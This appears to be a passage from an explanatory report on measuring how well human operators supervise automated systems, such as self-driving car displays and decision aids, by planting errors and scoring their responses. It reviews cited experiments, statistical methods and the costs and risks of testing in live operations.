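When windows differ in length, an error that remains unreported after six seconds provides less information than one that remains unreported after eight. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, can take this into account. The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the share of errors still unreported at time t as

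S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

with one term for each moment up to t at which someone reported an error. Here d is the number of errors reported at that moment, and n is the number that were still unreported just before it and whose windows were still open. If all the windows are the same length, this is simply the share of errors that nobody has yet reported.

The method assumes that errors whose windows close early are no harder to notice than the rest. This is reasonable when a random schedule decides when the next sign appears. It may be wrong when a window closes because the car has hit something, since the errors that leave the least time may also be the hardest to see. Researchers can avoid the problem by giving every error the same window, or by reporting the share of errors each operator caught while there was still time to brake.

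## What an injected-error score can and cannot show

Operator A in the invented drive reported 14 of the 20 injected errors. It is tempting to conclude that A was aware of 70 percent of what mattered. But an operator can know about a pedestrian and not report the missing box, or report the missing box and know little about the pedestrian. Let s be the share of errors for which the operator is aware of the relevant part of the scene, r the chance of a report when aware, and g the chance of a report when unaware. Then

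hit rate = s × r + (1 − s) × g

Someone with a hit rate of 70 percent could be aware of 80 percent of the errors and report 85 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest. Someone else with the same hit rate could be aware of only 60 percent of the errors and report all of those and a quarter of the rest. The first person knew about 40 percent of the errors they failed to report, while the second knew about none of the ones they failed to report.

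### Aware of the scene, but silent

An operator who watches the road and ignores the display won't notice any missing boxes, even if they know exactly where the pedestrians are. Others notice an error but think it harmless. The simulator passengers, for instance, had a button to press when they felt uneasy, not every time they heard a mistake.

Some people see a hazard and still expect the machine to deal with it. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) describes three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, who supervised a highly reliable automated car and could take over at any time. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 crashed while looking straight at the object, despite reminders to supervise or explicit instructions about the system's limits. The researchers attribute the crashes to wrong expectations,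 because these drivers had not understood that they needed to act. That is still a failure of situational awareness, but one of comprehension and projection rather than perception. A score that records only "did not brake" cannot distinguish this failure from a failure to see the hazard.

A person can also run out of time or lack the means to respond. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (2023) tested 32 people in a simulator, where the car once braked for an obstacle that did not exist. Twenty-five did not override the braking with the accelerator, although 16 of the 32 had received information about the system like that in a real car manual. The 25 probably noticed the braking, but they may not have known that the accelerator would cancel it, or the braking may have ended before they could decide.

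### A siren that meant something else

Participants may not realise that the researcher wants a response. Qu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Will You Be Aware?*, had 36 people perform chest compressions on a mannequin while an augmented-reality headset showed how deep and how fast they were pressing. The researchers planted incidents in the scene rather than errors in the headset's guidance, and they did not vary explanations or deadlines. In one trial the mannequin bled from its side, in another it vomited foam, and in a third a virtual ambulance approached with its siren on. The researchers told participants to monitor the victim and the surroundings and to use their own judgement about unusual events.

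Only one of the 36 participants tried to locate the ambulance. Most of the others thought the siren marked the end of the trial, a reasonable assumption in a laboratory when a loud noise follows a minute's work. The researchers therefore dropped the incident from their analysis. A simple count of responses would have given a miss rate of 97 percent, even though most people had evidently heard the siren.

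The two remaining incidents gave 60 trials from the 30 people with usable data. If a participant did nothing for five seconds, the headset blocked their view. Everyone then answered questions about what they had seen, what it meant and what they planned to do. The researchers rated awareness as poor in 24 trials, and in five of those the person had perceived the incident but failed at understanding it or deciding what to do. One participant saw blood, did not know what had happened and carried on. Another planned to press "faster but less hard".

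A third participant said they intended to wipe up the liquid but had not done so, and the researchers counted the mismatch as poor awareness. With a five-second limit, this person may only have been slow. The questions helped separate perception from understanding, but the researchers still had to decide what counted as a sensible plan. For example, they accepted stopping compressions to wait for professional help because many participants had no medical training.

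### Where people look and what they take in

Eye tracking records whether the operator looked at the error, but not whether they noticed it. People can miss an unexpected event at the very spot they are looking at, which is called inattentional blindness. According to *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* (2025), they are more likely to notice such events when their main task seems easy.

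People can also perceive things without looking directly at them. Stapel, El Hassnaoui and Happee (2020), in *Measuring Driver Perception*, tracked the gaze of 13 men as they drove through the Dutch city of Delft. The men steered and braked themselves, so there was no machine report to correct. After each of 91 left turns, they parked and tried to identify the road users they had just met from a set of pictures that included decoys.

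| How close the driver's gaze came | Share recognised |
|---|---|
| Within 2 degrees, road users who mattered for the turn | 40% |
| Within 2 degrees, all road users | 35% |
| Never within 10 degrees, all road users | 18% |
| Decoys the driver had not met | 7% |

The drivers recognised 18 percent of road users who had never come within 10 degrees of their gaze, well above the rate at which they picked decoys. Drivers may have looked at some of these road users before the car's cameras detected them, when the researchers could not yet measure gaze relative to them. The low recognition rate for road users whom drivers did look at is also ambiguous, because drivers may have forgotten some of them in the minute or so before the recognition task. A statistical model with all the gaze measures predicted recognition correctly 72.8 percent of the time, compared with 70.7 percent for always predicting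 that drivers would not recognise a road user.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) combined a record of what people inspected with questions about what they remembered. In their second experiment, 88 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. An alarm signaled each fault, and an aid diagnosed it and could carry out the repair. Students could reject the diagnosis after checking the system's readings, which stayed hidden until they clicked on them. The final diagnosis was wrong, and 11 students accepted it.

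The simulation stopped as soon as each student had decided, and the researchers asked which readings the student had checked and what the values were. Six of the 11 had not opened all the readings they needed. Four had opened them all but could not recall them correctly. Three of these four remembered the nitrogen flow as normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but it had been much too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid. An error count would not have distinguished among the 11, and a record of clicks would have grouped the four inattentive students with the one who knew.

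A follow-up question can also reveal more than people first report. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) ran five online experiments with about 25,000 people. In the first, people judged which arm of a briefly shown cross was longer. On the fourth trial a red line also appeared, and 28.6 percent said they had noticed nothing unusual. When the researchers then asked those people which side the line had been on, 63.6 percent chose correctly, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

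If a share k of the people who said "no" knew the side and the rest guessed, then k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.636, so k is about 27 percent. Alternatively, many people may have had a faint impression instead of a few having a clear one. It is also debatable whether a correct choice proves awareness. Still, the experiments undermine the idea that "no" means "saw nothing". In the fifth experiment, 71 percent of people who were shown an extra object reported one, as did 7 percent of people who were not. That corresponds to a criterion of 0.45, which means that as a group they were reluctant to say yes. These people were not supervising a machine, but an operator who has to interrupt a colleague or stop a vehicle has more reason to be reluctant.

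### Catching the fault without following the scene

Some display errors are obvious even to a person who knows nothing about the traffic, such as a box over empty road, a strip of the display that goes blank, or a label that flickers between "bus" and "bicycle". An operator could report every one of these errors without knowing that a child is about to step off the kerb.

If eight of the 20 errors in a test are of this kind, such an operator scores 40 percent with almost no awareness of the road. Researchers should therefore score those errors separately or leave them out of any measure of awareness. Spießl's lane-change test has a milder form of the problem. Drivers could catch nearly every error by comparing the signs with the car's lane on an empty road, so their success does not show whether they would have kept track of other traffic.

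Catching an injected error is better evidence that a person knows the scene when they couldn't have detected the error without that knowledge. In the life-support experiment, students could confirm that the diagnosis was wrong only by comparing it with the system's readings. Of the 77 who rejected it, 73 could recall every necessary reading they had checked.

Even then, the evidence covers only the part of the scene that the error tests. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025) warn in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* that awareness of one chosen hazard can hide lapses elsewhere. An operator who notices that the system missed a pedestrian may not know that a cyclist is approaching from behind.

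### Planted errors make people more watchful

People tested with planted errors also learn to expect them. Researchers call this reactivity, meaning that measuring a behavior changes it. In the resuscitation study, participants were about 31 percentage points more likely to show good awareness in the second of the two remaining incidents than in the first. They seem to have started looking for another incident after the first one surprised them.

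*Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Yang and Zhou, 2024) compared drives with and without errors. Sixty-seven licensed drivers played Tetris in a simulator while the car drove itself, and had to take control when the car issued a request. On one drive of about 15 minutes, the car issued four correct requests. On the other, it issued two correct requests and one false alarm, and failed to issue a request when one was needed. The order of the drives varied between participants. They received no explanations for the requests, and rated their own situational awareness from 0 to 3 every 30 seconds.

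Ratings were higher on the drive with errors (F(1,56) = 5.31, p = .025). The errors also affected trust, and drivers looked at the road more often and at the game less. All of them had heard in advance that the car could miss obstacles or raise false alarms, so experiencing real errors had an effect beyond that of the warning. The comparison may understate this effect, because participants who had the error drive first could have stayed alert during the second drive.

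However, these were self-ratings, and people may feel more alert after an error without learning much about the road. A model in the study that predicted the ratings from gaze and other measurements gives some reason to doubt them. More looks at the game were associated with higher self-rated awareness, and more looks at the road ahead with lower, which Avetisyan and colleagues call counterintuitive.

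First failures have the clearest effect on behaviour. In the life-support experiment, half of the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and all of them received one at the end. Two of the 44 students who had seen an early failure accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. That is only 11 mistakes in total, but the students who had seen an early failure also checked more. In the groups with the longer session, they opened 97 percent of the necessary readings, and the others opened 92 percent. Their trust slowly recovered as the aid kept being right, but they continued to check.

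The length of the reliable run mattered less than expected. Among students who had not yet seen a failure, six of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did after 20. These runs lasted two hours at most, but a real operator may go months without seeing a serious error. In the invented ten-minute drive with 20 errors, the first error is therefore the closest to a real surprise. The response to the twentieth comes from a driver who has learned that the display goes wrong about twice a minute.

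### How often errors occur

Frequency can change the hit rate even if awareness stays the same. An operator who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should demand more evidence when errors are rare. If p is the share of outputs that are wrong, and misses and false reports count equally, the best criterion is

c = ln((1 − p)/p) / d'

For an operator with a sensitivity of 2, this gives very different scores at different error rates:

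| Share of outputs that are wrong | Best criterion (c) | Errors caught | False report rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 0.80 | 58% | 3.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.30 | 10% | 0.05% |

Real operators don't follow this formula exactly, and they should demand less evidence if a miss could kill someone. But the direction of the change means that any test that makes errors common in order to collect enough of them will probably overstate the hit rate for a machine that rarely fails. Rare errors also slowed people's responses in Buld's ball-sorting experiment. Sensitivity should carry over to the workplace better than the hit rate, provided that people look as carefully when errors are rare, though boredom makes that doubtful.

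### Remedies and what they cost

Each of these doubts has a partial remedy, though some of the remedies get in each other's way.

| Doubt about the score | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The operator reports errors too readily, or too reluctantly | Control outputs: correct displays of similar scenes | A longer test |
| The operator knew but did not report | A follow-up question during a pause | An interruption, and more suspicion afterwards |
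| The error was too well hidden, or too glaring | Graded visibility, with several errors at each level | A pilot group and many more errors |
| Earlier errors made the operator watchful | Few injections per person | Many more participants |
| The operator misread the task or thought the error harmless | A debriefing at the end | Faded memories and invented reasons |

A follow-up question works best when it forces a choice. People may answer yes to "Did you see the pedestrian?" out of politeness. If they are asked "Which of these four places had a pedestrian in it?" instead, a guesser has a 25 percent chance of being right, and the researcher can allow for that. Some pauses should come when the display is correct, so that a pause doesn't reveal an error. The question should also come quickly, because the drivers in Delft recognised so little after a minute.

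Grading injected errors by how easy they are to see can show why someone misses errors, as well as how many they miss. For example, two hypothetical operators each report 12 of 18 errors. One catches all six easy errors, four of the six moderate ones and two of the six hard ones, as expected of someone who has trouble seeing them. The other catches four at each level. This operator was probably often looking elsewhere, trusted the display, or was unsure which errors to report, since poor eyesight or a cluttered scene would not explain missing a third of the easy errors. With only six errors at each level, chance could account for some of the difference between the operators.

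Reducing the number of injected errors is the remedy that requires the most participants. Nartker and colleagues gave each person only one critical trial, because a person can be surprised only once, so they needed thousands of people. Among the 44 students who had seen no wrong diagnosis before the final one, the hit rate was 80 percent (95 percent confidence interval about 65 to 89 percent). That estimate is precise enough to describe a group, but we can infer almost nothing from it about any one student. An organisation that wants to assess individual operators has to use repeated errors and accept that the operators will be more watchful than usual.

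Debriefing takes little effort and would quickly expose a misunderstanding like the one about the siren. It is less reliable for explaining a particular decision. The student who accepted the aid's diagnosis despite knowing that the readings contradicted it could not give Manzey and colleagues a clear reason.

### Checking the score against other measures

The natural way to validate an injected-error score is to compare it with SAGAT or SPAM answers from the same people. Smith and colleagues' design could support this comparison. Their 31 participants ran a flight simulation in which they lost money for every second a fault remained uncorrected. The simulation paused 12 times for 18 questions about its current and future state. Researchers could test whether people who corrected faults quickly also answered more questions correctly, although the faults were in the simulated aircraft and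 were not false reports of what was outside it.

In the resuscitation study, awareness labels that combined answers to SAGAT-style questions with observed behaviour correlated at only 0.26 with participants' SART self-ratings, so the two measures shared about 7 percent of their variance. When the researchers required correct answers at all three levels of questioning, the correlation fell to 0.15 and was no longer significant. Stapel and colleagues cite a 2018 study by de Winter and colleagues in which eye movements were a better predictor than SAGAT scores of how well people supervised a task.

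Two tests that measure the same thing can correlate weakly if each contains random error. The highest correlation to expect is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which is about 0.59 for reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.7. A short test with few injected errors may have low reliability, so researchers should estimate reliability before concluding that two measures disagree.

Comparing answers error by error would be more informative than comparing totals. For example, after removing a pedestrian's bounding box, the researcher could pause the simulation and ask the participant whether anyone was standing there.

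| | Reported the missing box | Did not report it |
|---|---|---|
| Knew about the pedestrian | Noticed the conflict between road and display | Ignored the display, trusted it, ran out of time or saw no need to report |
| Did not know | Noticed the box vanish, or guessed | Probably unaware |

A clearer instruction or an easier way to respond might be enough to help people in the top right cell, but it wouldn't help those in the bottom right cell, who hadn't seen the pedestrian.

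### Planting errors in live operations

Testing people at work would avoid the artificial setting, and airports already do this by adding fictional weapons to X-ray images of bags. This is fairly safe because the bag stays where it is, the software shows screeners that the weapon was fictional as soon as they respond, and they have time to look again, but a moving car has none of these safeguards.

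Injecting errors into the software that controls the car is too dangerous on a public road. Changing only the display is safer but still carries some risk. Twenty errors an hour, each lasting five seconds, would make the display wrong for 100 seconds in every hour. If real emergencies occurred at random, about one in 36 would coincide with a planted error. The operator might then be looking at a false box when a real pedestrian stepped out, or lack a box that would have helped.

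Responding to a planted error can also cause harm, such as a rear-end collision when an operator brakes hard for a phantom. The organisation could ask for a button press instead, but then the operator would be practising the wrong reaction to a real failure. Operators may also come to assume that any error is a test. If an organisation plants one error an hour and the machine makes one serious error of its own every 100 hours, about 99 percent of these errors are planted.

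An organisation that still wants to test live could restrict planted errors to stationary vehicles, have a second operator watch an unaltered display, and restore the correct picture as soon as anything unexpected happens. These precautions cost money and exclude the fast-moving situations that matter most. Test tracks allow real cars and braking without endangering other traffic, as in the garbage-bag experiments, but they are expensive and drivers know they are on a test track.

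A cheaper option is to record an ordinary shift, plant errors in the recording, and mix it with unaltered recordings for operators to review. The scenes are real, and nobody on the road is at risk. But operators know that braking won't change anything, so the test can measure how well they notice errors but not whether they would intervene.
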